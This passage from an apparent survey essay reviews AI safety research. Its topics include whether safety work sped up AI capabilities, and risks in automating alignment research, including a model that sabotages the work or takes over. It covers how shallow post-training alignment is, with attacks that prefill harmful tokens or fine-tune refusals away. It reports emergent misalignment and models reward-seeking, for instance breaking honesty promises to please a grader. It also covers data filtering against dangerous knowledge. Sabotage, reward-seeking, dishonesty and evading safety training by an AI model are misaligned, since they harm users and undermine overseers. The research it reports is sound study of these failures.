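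Ngo is especially critical of arguments about an "overhang", a stock of unused potential, such as idle computing power, that could make later progress dangerously sudden. People who make these arguments think it is safer to use up the potential early. Ngo says that safety researchers applied this reasoning to algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, always assuming that some other bottleneck would slow AI down later. One reader defended the argument, saying it implied only that if powerful AI came sooner, fewer chips would exist and the final stretch would be slower, not that early work would delay powerful AI. Marks, who disagrees with Ngo about much else, thought the overhang arguments looked "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

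Ngo complains that safety researchers tended to produce the opposite of what they said they wanted, which he calls "pessimization". He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he thinks a community that tolerates pessimization should not be trusted with power. He would give up "alignment research" as a cause and promote careful science by people of integrity. He thinks they should choose projects as if many others would copy their choice, and say publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, so that others can notice when those beliefs turn out to be false.

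An earlier post, *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure*, had already argued that ordinary causes of failure explain most of the cases. Several replies to the 2026 essay made the related objection that the people Ngo criticises mostly saw speeding up AI as a drawback but thought the benefits outweighed it, so he would have to estimate both to show that they were wrong. Ngo replied that nobody can make such estimates reliably, and proposed that the community treat appeals to them as rationalisation unless the speaker has earned unusual trust. One critic thought this would rule out too many good plans, and it would also make honest mistakes hard to tell from self-deception.

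Ngo did change his mind on some details. He had criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with scale, but withdrew the criticism when readers showed him evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper by about six months. He also learned that Yudkowsky, one of the field's leading pessimists, had praised an early OpenAI paper on RLHF for measuring how the method broke down under too much optimisation. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time.

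### What the history can support

The history is good evidence that work done in the name of safety sped up product development. Hassabis credited RLHF with making chatbots possible, and he had no reason to flatter safety researchers. Marks also found many of Ngo's cases convincing.

It does not show that the products would never have been developed otherwise. Christiano notes that ordinary researchers working on language at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and that the pretraining of GPT models had nothing to do with alignment. But a fair comparison is hard to find. When Christiano said that John Schulman at OpenAI would have developed RLHF for reasons other than safety, Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety. Habryka wanted to see an RLHF team with no links to Christiano's circle, but by then the leading companies had all employed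 people from it, so nobody can say how long a company without such people would have taken.

The history also doesn't rule out safety work that can be separated from capability work. Ngo praises Anthropic's early research into the circuits inside neural networks, among other projects, but he rejects the label "alignment research" as a guide to which projects are good. His selection of cases also leaves out work that researchers chose not to do. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, recalled that in early 2023 the group saw that language models were held back by having no room to write out their thoughts. The members recognised that fixing this would be an easy way to make models more capable, and published nothing. They got almost no credit for it and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Such restraint doesn't lead to products like ChatGPT, so a history of famous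 products will make it look rarer than it is.

The verdict also depends on the comparison. One reader thought it implausible that alignment would be further along, at a given level of capability, if the safety community had never existed, but plausible that it would be further along if safety researchers had refused to work on capability.

One researcher on the Safetywashing study, replying to Ngo, recommended reporting how strongly a safety benchmark correlates with general capability instead of arguing about its relevance in words. That would expose some mislabelled projects, but it would not measure commercial effects like those of RLHF.

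### Automating alignment research

The dispute matters most for plans to have AI do alignment research. According to Ngo, Anthropic has pushed hard for this. He objects that a model trained to do alignment research is almost as useful for capability research, since both involve reading papers, designing experiments and writing code. He can easily imagine such a project, had it existed a few years ago, inventing the reasoning models that later raised scores in mathematics and programming.

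In Marks's case for automation, each generation of AI must meet two conditions: it does not take over, and it is useful enough to help people make sure that the next generation meets both conditions. To be useful in this way, it must be capable of the work and not sabotage it. If every generation meets both conditions, people never have to align a vastly superior system on their own.

However, the plan can fail at any handover. If each handover independently has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that ten in a row all go well is only about 60%. Ngo adds that nobody has a reliable measure of how close a model is to taking over, so a developer could believe the plan was working until it failed.

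Speed matters as well as reliability. In the earlier example, unsafe advanced AI was ten years of work away and safe advanced AI was fifteen. If automation makes all research five times as fast, the unsafe system arrives in two years and the safe one in three. The unsafe system still comes first, and the gap shrinks from five years to one, but people also have much less time to react. For the safe system to come first, automation has to speed up work on it more than 1.5 times as much as it speeds up work on the unsafe one.

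AI may well speed up capability research more than alignment research. Models improve fastest at tasks that a program can check, and capability research has many of these, such as lowering a loss or raising a benchmark score. Alignment research involves more tasks with no clear score. Marks gives the example of investigating an incident and writing a report that leaves the reader with a broadly accurate picture. He accepts that AI speeds up this kind of work much less.

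A developer who followed Hendrycks and Mazeika could try to correct the imbalance by training models on tasks that are hard to score. But customers want those skills too. Ngo expects that learning to grade such tasks will be the next big bottleneck for capabilities, and that grading methods will work well enough to improve current products but not to supervise much stronger models. If he is right, the training that best prepares a model for alignment research will also be among the most valuable for making it more capable.

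The skills needed for alignment and capability research may be inseparable, but a company can still choose which kind of research to use them for. It can set the same model to work on a faster training method or on a test for deception, and it decides how much computing power each project gets. Whether automation favours alignment therefore depends heavily on a choice that the company can later reverse. Marks supports requiring AI companies to spend a substantial share of their computing power on research that they publish. Outsiders could check whether a company had done so without judging its motives, though somebody would still have to decide which of the published research counted as safety work.

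## How deep alignment added after pretraining goes

Most alignment training still takes place after pretraining. The case for designing safety in earlier assumes that this later training hides a model's hazardous capabilities and tendencies without removing them. If that is right, a polite assistant could easily return to the base model's behavior. The oldest evidence for this view is that turning a base model into an assistant takes little training.

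### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. By "alignment" they meant any training that turns a base model into an assistant, which is broader than training it to respect its developers' intentions.

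If the hypothesis is true, a small set of good examples should be enough to align a pretrained model. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning or human preference data. They took 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. LIMA also beat a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

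These figures are less impressive than they look, because ties count in LIMA's favour and GPT-4 still won the other 57% of comparisons. Crowd workers comparing two short answers may also judge them largely on style, which is what a few examples should teach if the hypothesis is right. LIMA did less well on safety. Only 13 of its training examples showed an assistant declining all or part of a request. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with a malicious purpose, and it was more likely to respond unsafely when the user implied that purpose without stating it.

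*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that such studies show superficial methods can align a model to some degree, but do not show how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* adds that supporters of the hypothesis have relied on three kinds of evidence: that a few examples are enough, that training needs to change only a few parameters, or that a good prompt works without any training. One can be true without the others, since a developer could use millions of examples to adjust a handful of parameters. The paper proposes a more precise definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

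The part of the hypothesis about capability no longer holds up well, because reinforcement learning now supplies much of a frontier model's skill. The part about alignment is harder to judge, because a habit a model learns from 1,000 examples could still be reliable, just as a driver can learn in a minute to keep left and then do so for years. To find out whether safety training is reliable, researchers had to look at what it changes.

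### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two small assistants, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with their base models. They took 330 harmful requests and wrote out a harmful answer to each with the help of another model. They then gave the assistant and its base model the same request and the same opening of the harmful answer, and compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to the next token. The measure of difference was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

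D = Σ p_aligned(token) × ln [p_aligned(token) / p_base(token)]

The sum runs over every token that could come next, and D is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose the aligned model starts with a refusal 96% of the time and the base model 20% of the time. Counting only refusal and non-refusal as outcomes, D is about 1.39. If, forty tokens later, the aligned model gives some continuation a probability of 50% and the base model gives it 45%, D is only 0.005.

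In the real models, too, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the assistant continued it much as the base model would have. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and safety training had mostly changed the probability of such openings.

An opening like this has a large effect even on a model with no safety training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2%. The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin this way seldom go on to help. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut and teach the opening alone. In an extreme case, the model never writes the first token of a harmful answer but would certainly write the rest if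 that token were there:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest | first token) = 0 × 1 = 0

Ordinary tests would find this model perfectly safe.

Qi and colleagues suggest why training mainly teaches a model to open with a refusal, and not to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example conversations for supervised fine-tuning do not write half a harmful answer and then a refusal, so the model never trains on that case. In reinforcement learning, once the model opens with a refusal nearly every time, it almost never produces a harmful opening for training to correct.

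To supply the missing examples, they fine-tuned the Llama assistant further on 256 "recovery examples", in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. They also included ordinary requests to keep the assistant useful. The share of harmful answers fell in every kind of test.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The reply already starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42% | 3% |
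| The reply already starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57% | 5% |
| A computer-optimised attack on the prompt | 37% | 18% |
| Altered settings for choosing each token | 55% | 11% |

The model's answers to ordinary requests hardly suffered. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model went from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The improvement on all these tests suggests that the attacks all succeeded because the models' safety training had little effect beyond the opening words of a refusal. This shallowness was therefore partly due to a gap in the training data, which developers can fill. However, the experiments covered only refusals in small models, so they provide little evidence about how deeply post-training can instil honesty, which has no standard opening phrase.

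Later work found that models retain more of their alignment than their behaviour suggests. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined the internal state of aligned models as they wrote harmful answers. The state at the words of the answer only weakly distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the state at that marker distinguished them clearly, and more so as the answer got longer. The models could detect the harm but had not learned to act on it partway through a reply.

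### Elasticity

Even a deeper effect on behaviour may wear off. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models are "elastic", meaning that when trained further, they tend to keep what they learned from large datasets and lose what they learned from small ones.

Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a dataset well can store it in less space, so the loss of compression measures how far the model has moved away from that dataset. The central relation is

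F ∝ |D_i| × ΔD_KL(P_model ‖ P_i)

Here |D_i| is the size of dataset i, and ΔD_KL is the change in the divergence between the model's outputs and that dataset. F, the strength of the disturbance, is the same for every dataset, so the change is inversely proportional to the dataset's size. Ji and colleagues compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same force pulls on each spring and the stiffest stretches least.

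The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on about 130 times as many tokens in pretraining as in post-training. If the relation held exactly, a small disturbance would move the model about 130 times as far from its post-training data as from its pretraining data.

That figure is only an illustration. The theorem describes a model that learns from all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, an assumption Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how much a model learns from reinforcement learning.

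Experiments by Ji and colleagues give more direct evidence. In one, they fine-tuned Llama2-7B on Alpaca, a set of example instructions and answers, and saved versions of the model a third and two thirds of the way through. They collected answers from both versions and trained each on the other's. Moving the later version back towards the earlier one gave a training loss of 0.1589, 21% lower than the 0.2018 for moving the earlier version forward. The backward direction had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, though some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721, for instance).

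Ji and colleagues found it easier to train a model back to an earlier version than forward to a later one, and they take this as a sign that the pretrained model resists change. A simpler explanation may be that the later version had already learned from everything the earlier one had seen, so going back meant relearning familiar material, while going forward required learning something new. That would make going back easier even if the pretrained model did not resist change.

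A second experiment is harder to explain away. Ji and colleagues trained models towards good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then trained them in the opposite direction. Models that had received more of the first training started out better, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse than models that had received less. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, as expected if the models were returning to an earlier state. It was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The models had up to 7 billion parameters, and Ji and colleagues could not afford to test elasticity across a whole training pipeline.

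### What further training does to conduct

Further training can undo safety training, even by accident. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers to harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, although the new data contained nothing harmful. The damage is not inevitable, since Gemma's rate rose only from 1.8% to 2.0% on the same task. People who try to remove safety training from a model they control can usually do so more thoroughly.

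Training can also create bad conduct that was not there before. In emergent misalignment, narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on examples of an assistant that wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humanity. In a control experiment, the examples contained the same code, but the user asked for it to be insecure for a good reason, such as a computer security class, and the general misbehaviour did not appear. The model had apparently learned from what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

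*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists several later studies that found the same kind of effect, including one whose training data looked harmless.

Emergent misalignment is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training changes only format. Training on a small dataset about code changed what the model said about power, people and its own aims, so post-training can affect behavior well outside the subject of its data. But the base model had been trained on a great deal of fiction and argument about malicious machines, and the later training may only have made it adopt a character it could already play. If so, the harmful behavior originated in pretraining, and post-training determined whether it appeared.

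### Reinforcement learning and the grader

Developers train their products heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever a grader scores highly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether this training teaches a model to do what the grader rewards instead of what its users or developers want, a tendency they call reward-seeking.

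Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by doing something its designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that notices it could pass a programming test by writing the expected outputs into its code. It reasons that a grader would probably catch this, so it solves the problem properly. The model is reward-seeking but does not reward hack, and it behaves exactly as the developer hoped.

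Because the two motives usually lead to the same action, Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, had to make them conflict. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and fine-tuned two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader prefers some feature f and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then did the same tasks, and the researchers calculated

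gap = R(grader prefers f) − R(leadership prefers f)

where R is the share of answers with feature f. A model that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that ignores both has a gap of zero, and one that always sides with the leadership has a gap of −100. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap identified the right one each time.

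They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking its promise. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke it.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
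|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents. The change over the run was in how much its honesty depended on what it thought would score well.

Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence also tended to rise during the run. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users against the leadership, the gap stayed flat or changed less, so the model had not simply become more suggestible. Explicitly training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward hack had a similar effect, raising its average gap from 33 to 86 points.

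The trend in o3 varied in strength across the tests, which mainly covered programming. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the result on Olmo 3 during a training course and found no effect. One person's attempt does not settle the matter, but it is a reason to doubt that every run of reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers. The o3 versions had also received no alignment training, so they show that capability training can produce a bad disposition, but not how much of it would survive the safety training that a released model receives.

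Højmark and colleagues give reasons to expect that some misaligned models would get through training. A model that seeks reward and correctly guesses what the grader wants scores as well as an aligned model, so training doesn't penalise it. If developers catch it misbehaving and train against that, it may learn only that this particular act lowers its score. OpenAI found that by the end of such a run, models reasoned so elaborately about how they were being assessed that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested.

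### Why a trait spreads

To prevent this, developers need to know which features of training make a tendency more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring them called trait selection decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less frequent during reinforcement learning. Until now, people have mostly discussed these pressures qualitatively. The team tested the framework on several training pipelines and models.

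A simplified calculation, which is not theirs, shows how such pressure can build up. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a task involve reasoning about the grader, and that these earn an average reward of 0.8 while the rest earn 0.6. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their reward, the odds of grader-reasoning rise by a third every round:

odds after n rounds = (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.8 / 0.6)^n

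After ten rounds the share has grown from 10% to 66%. Had it started at 1%, it would have reached only 15%.

The starting point therefore matters as well as the reward. Geodesic studies the dispositions a model brings from pretraining, midtraining and early fine-tuning into heavy reinforcement learning, and its paper *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics". If Geodesic is right, alignment work done before heavy reinforcement learning could have a large effect on the resulting model, even if nobody would notice the difference beforehand.

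*Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on another toy model, that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Working out what the grader rewards helps on every programming test, while a trick that exploits one test is useless on the next. If the tasks are varied enough, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Developers value variety because it makes models more generally capable, so the pressure toward reward-seeking would come from good capability training, not carelessness.

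In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) describes the mechanism in terms of motives, saying that a well-rewarded action strengthens whatever motive produced it, and that the motive then carries over to similar tasks. This mechanism doesn't favour bad motives, so if honesty produced the rewarded action, honesty should carry over too.

### Post-training that reaches further

OpenAI has tried to make good traits spread in this way. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning on realistic situations from fields such as health, science and education that call for truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk or willingness to accept correction. Samyani and Jozdien report in *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026) that this broadly improved results on several alignment benchmarks.

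OpenAI did not publish its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own and repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. The model improved in fields that the training had not covered and on separate alignment tests, and it became harder to push into a hostile role. The results were much weaker on other models. They suspect that their data was not good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

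Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found that brief training can also generalise. They had AI agents search for ways to correct ten faults, including deception and flattery, using training runs of about half an hour on a single GPU. The best methods substantially reduced the targeted faults and largely preserved capability. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The effects of brief training are therefore not necessarily shallow, although these tests did not measure whether the improvement would survive further training.

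Other methods try to make alignment last further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) arranged preference training in stages and measured how strongly it suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded, average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

The best evidence on durability comes from Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*. They used a small model with safety built into its pretraining to teach an ordinary pretrained model of the same size. They had the student generate its own replies to safety prompts and used the teacher to correct the student's probabilities at every token. The student and a comparison model then received standard safety training, followed by fine-tuning on mathematics. The rate of successful attacks rose by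 5.0 percentage points for the student and 11.6 for the comparison model. The student also scored higher than its teacher on general ability, averaging 48% against 27%. These results suggest that a model can gain more durable safety after pretraining, but the method requires a teacher that had safety built into its own pretraining.

### Post-training and the three tests

Post-training comes after pretraining, so it fails the timing test of designed-in safety. Whether it passes the other two tests, absence and inseparability, depends on the hazard and on who controls the model.

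Alignment added after pretraining is mostly separable from a model's abilities. Fine-tuning can remove safety training while leaving those abilities intact, sometimes as an unintended side effect. Developers can make this harder by penalising changes to the first few tokens of a reply during fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues did this for the first five tokens, a Llama model fine-tuned to summarise conversations gave harmful answers 3% of the time instead of 23%, and summarised almost as well. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can impose this penalty, but anyone who has downloaded a model's parameters can fine-tune it without the penalty.

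Post-training has its best chance at removing a hazard entirely, but only for some hazards. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and recovery examples only make the refusal more persistent. But if training replaces a tendency to deceive with a tendency to be honest, and the change holds in unfamiliar situations, the hazard is gone unless someone trains it back in. The work on beneficial traits suggests this is partly possible. A reward-seeking model could pass the same tests, so developers would need experiments like Højmark and colleagues', which change what the model believes about the grader and check whether it stays honest.

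## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Data filtering tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing documents from the corpus before training, while refusal training leaves that knowledge in the model. Filtering is the closest counterpart in AI to Kletz's "What you don't have, can't leak", because nobody can talk a model into revealing something it never learned. But the developer has to find the documents to remove among hundreds of millions.

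### How to filter a corpus

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered a corpus to remove biology that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained models on what was left. Their method had five steps.

1. **Define the topic.** They took WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP benchmark described earlier, as the measure of what the model should not know. Its questions are harmless in themselves but cover related subjects, such as how viruses become more infectious. A collection of 24,453 documents on the same subjects served as examples of what to remove.
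2. **Flag with a word list.** A language model extracted key terms from those documents. A simple text search then passed every document with fewer than two of the terms, which was about 92% of the pretraining corpus.
3. **Score with a classifier.** A small model, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, estimated how likely each flagged document was to contain the unwanted material. This step can rescue a school biology lesson that happens to mention pathogens twice.
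4. **Remove and replace.** They deleted the documents that failed and made up the difference with other text, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.
5. **Train and test.** They trained otherwise identical models on the original and the filtered corpus, then compared them on dangerous questions, on ordinary ones, and after attempts to put the knowledge back.

The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, and the classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

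Screening documents with a word list before running the classifier saves computing time and keeps more harmless documents in the training data. Suppose one document in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Run on a million documents, it deletes 950 dangerous documents and 9,990 harmless ones, and misses 50 dangerous ones. If a word list first clears 92% of the documents, the classifier checks only the remaining 8% and, at the same error rate, deletes only about 800 harmless ones. In practice, the classifier would make more mistakes on these documents because they are the hardest to tell apart, and the word list would clear some dangerous ones.

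### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and Casper's team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strong filter deleted every document the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. A weaker version used the classifier during midtraining, which reduced deletions at that stage to 4.96%.

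WMDP-Bio scores were an unreliable measure of whether a model lacked dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version that presented each option separately and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them.

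On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but a post-training method called circuit breaking reduced correct answers more. Circuit breaking fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material while leaving its processing of other text unchanged. Neither method lowered scores for general knowledge, common sense or reading by much.

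The two methods differed far more under attack.

| Attack | Filtered model | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| 16 solved questions in the prompt | Resisted partly | Resisted better |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text | Unaffected | Soon stopped working |
| Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about the dangerous topics | Resisted for about 10,000 steps | Lasted less than a tenth as long |
| The answer supplied in the prompt | Failed | Resisted |
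| Fine-tuning and the answer in the prompt | Failed | Failed |

The fine-tuning results are the best evidence that removing dangerous knowledge early protects a model in a way that late training does not. Even harmless training can uncover the knowledge in a circuit-broken model because the model still contains it, whereas a filtered model needs data to learn the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack ran for about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost around $140 if each GPU rented for $4 an hour. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make. That obstacle is greatest for people without expertise, who would also gain the most from a knowledgeable model, and it would do less to stop a government laboratory.

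The weakness in the fourth row is hard to fix. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well because they had learned to read and reason from the rest of the training data. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model blocked this, a good example of two safeguards that fail for different reasons. But both safeguards failed when the researchers fine-tuned the combined model and then supplied the abstract.

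The team also tried to give the models false beliefs rather than just leave them ignorant, but this failed. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents with false information and added the results to midtraining. Training on this text often raised the models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that even false biology taught the models enough of the field's language to guess better.

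The models were also weak for their size and had not been trained as assistants. The questions tested facts, not whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. O'Brien has since written that filtering alone is not enough for models with public parameters, and he worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but to stop working as models become more capable.

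### Anthropic's experiment

A filter can do well on labelled examples without changing the model. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of classifier at Anthropic for detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored five of them by F1, which combines the share of dangerous documents a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct; a perfect score is 1.

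Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of the forbidden content, scored 0.96 on a set of labelled examples but cost too much to run over a whole corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Chen and colleagues combined the two, using the small model to flag documents and the large one to check them. Models trained on the filtered corpus did slightly *better* on dangerous questions than models trained on the unfiltered one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the labelled examples, which language models had written, were too unlike real documents to be a good test.

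The small classifier alone worked best. At the chosen threshold it lowered accuracy on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, they measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points better than guessing, so it had little dangerous knowledge to lose. The filter removed a third of that advantage, with no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge. O'Brien and Casper's team got a larger effect, partly by deleting much more text. Chen and colleagues left it to later work to measure how much knowledge an attacker could restore by fine-tuning.

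### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that filtering works only if the developer identifies almost every document that contributes to a capability, and that tracing capabilities to documents is still an open research problem. If the capability survives filtering, the developer has to adjust the corpus and pay for another training run.

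Another approach leaves dangerous documents in the training data and controls where the model stores what it learns from them. Igor Shilov and colleagues, working with Anthropic, described one such method, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). The developer sets aside some of the parameters in each layer of the network before training. Training on documents labelled as dangerous adjusts only those parameters. Training on documents labelled as safe switches them off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Training on unlabelled text adjusts all the parameters. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

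The method's advantage over filtering is in how it handles documents that the labels miss. Once the reserved parameters have become good at virology, the model relies mostly on them to process an unlabelled virology paper too, so much of what it learns from that paper is also stored in them. Shilov and colleagues tested this on small models, removing one language from a bilingual model and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When the labels were faulty, their method was better than filtering at balancing forgetting the target with keeping everything else. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as after a standard unlearning method.

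The company would also have two models from one training run, the complete one and the safer one. It could offer the complete model to a vaccine laboratory and the safer one to everyone else. But training would still put the dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the model, where it would stay until someone deleted it. A thief who copied the complete model would have all of it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

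By 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but O'Brien and Casper's team found none that gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, or how well the filter worked. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a comparison when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that anyone can now download.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. The company traced the improvement to security material in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

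Moonshot then ran an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. An agent receives a program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
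| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57 points higher than its predecessor. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or a sixth. More attempts might recover most of that loss. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the released model, which solved 81% of tasks within three attempts, would have a 43% chance per attempt, compared with 54% for the uncut version. With five attempts, it would then solve about 94%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the gain would be smaller, but attackers can usually try more than three times.

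Government testers also found that the remaining skill is considerable. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the predecessor, Kimi K3, significantly below the most recent frontier models. By December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the released K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three simulated networks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

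Filtering did much less here than in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because Moonshot started filtering late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so the cuts could not affect anything K3 had learned in its original pretraining. The 81% therefore doesn't measure how well a model could hack if it had never read about hacking.

The more important reason is probably that exploiting software flaws depends more on general programming skill than on rare facts. Which mutations let a virus spread through the air is a fact that somebody had to discover, and relatively few documents contain it. Exploiting a flaw mostly means reading code closely, working out what it will do with strange input, and trying things until one works. In Moonshot's test, the agent also gets the source code and a hint, so the test resembles the open-book questions that the filtered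 biology models answered well. A developer could remove every tutorial on hacking and still have a model that could work out much of it, and removing the programming material as well would leave a model without commercial value.

Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. It says it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's own figures, DeepSeek's open model was also better at these tasks. This is a reasonable argument about how much one release adds to the danger, but it doesn't make the model safe. If every developer follows the same rule, the general level of hacking skill can still rise as fast as closed models improve.

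### When toxic data helps

Kenneth Li and colleagues argued in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that removing examples of some kinds of bad behaviour from training data may be a mistake. They trained a series of 1-billion-parameter models on ordinary web text mixed with posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, varying the share of 4chan posts from 0 to 25%. As expected, base models trained on more 4chan posts produced more toxic text.

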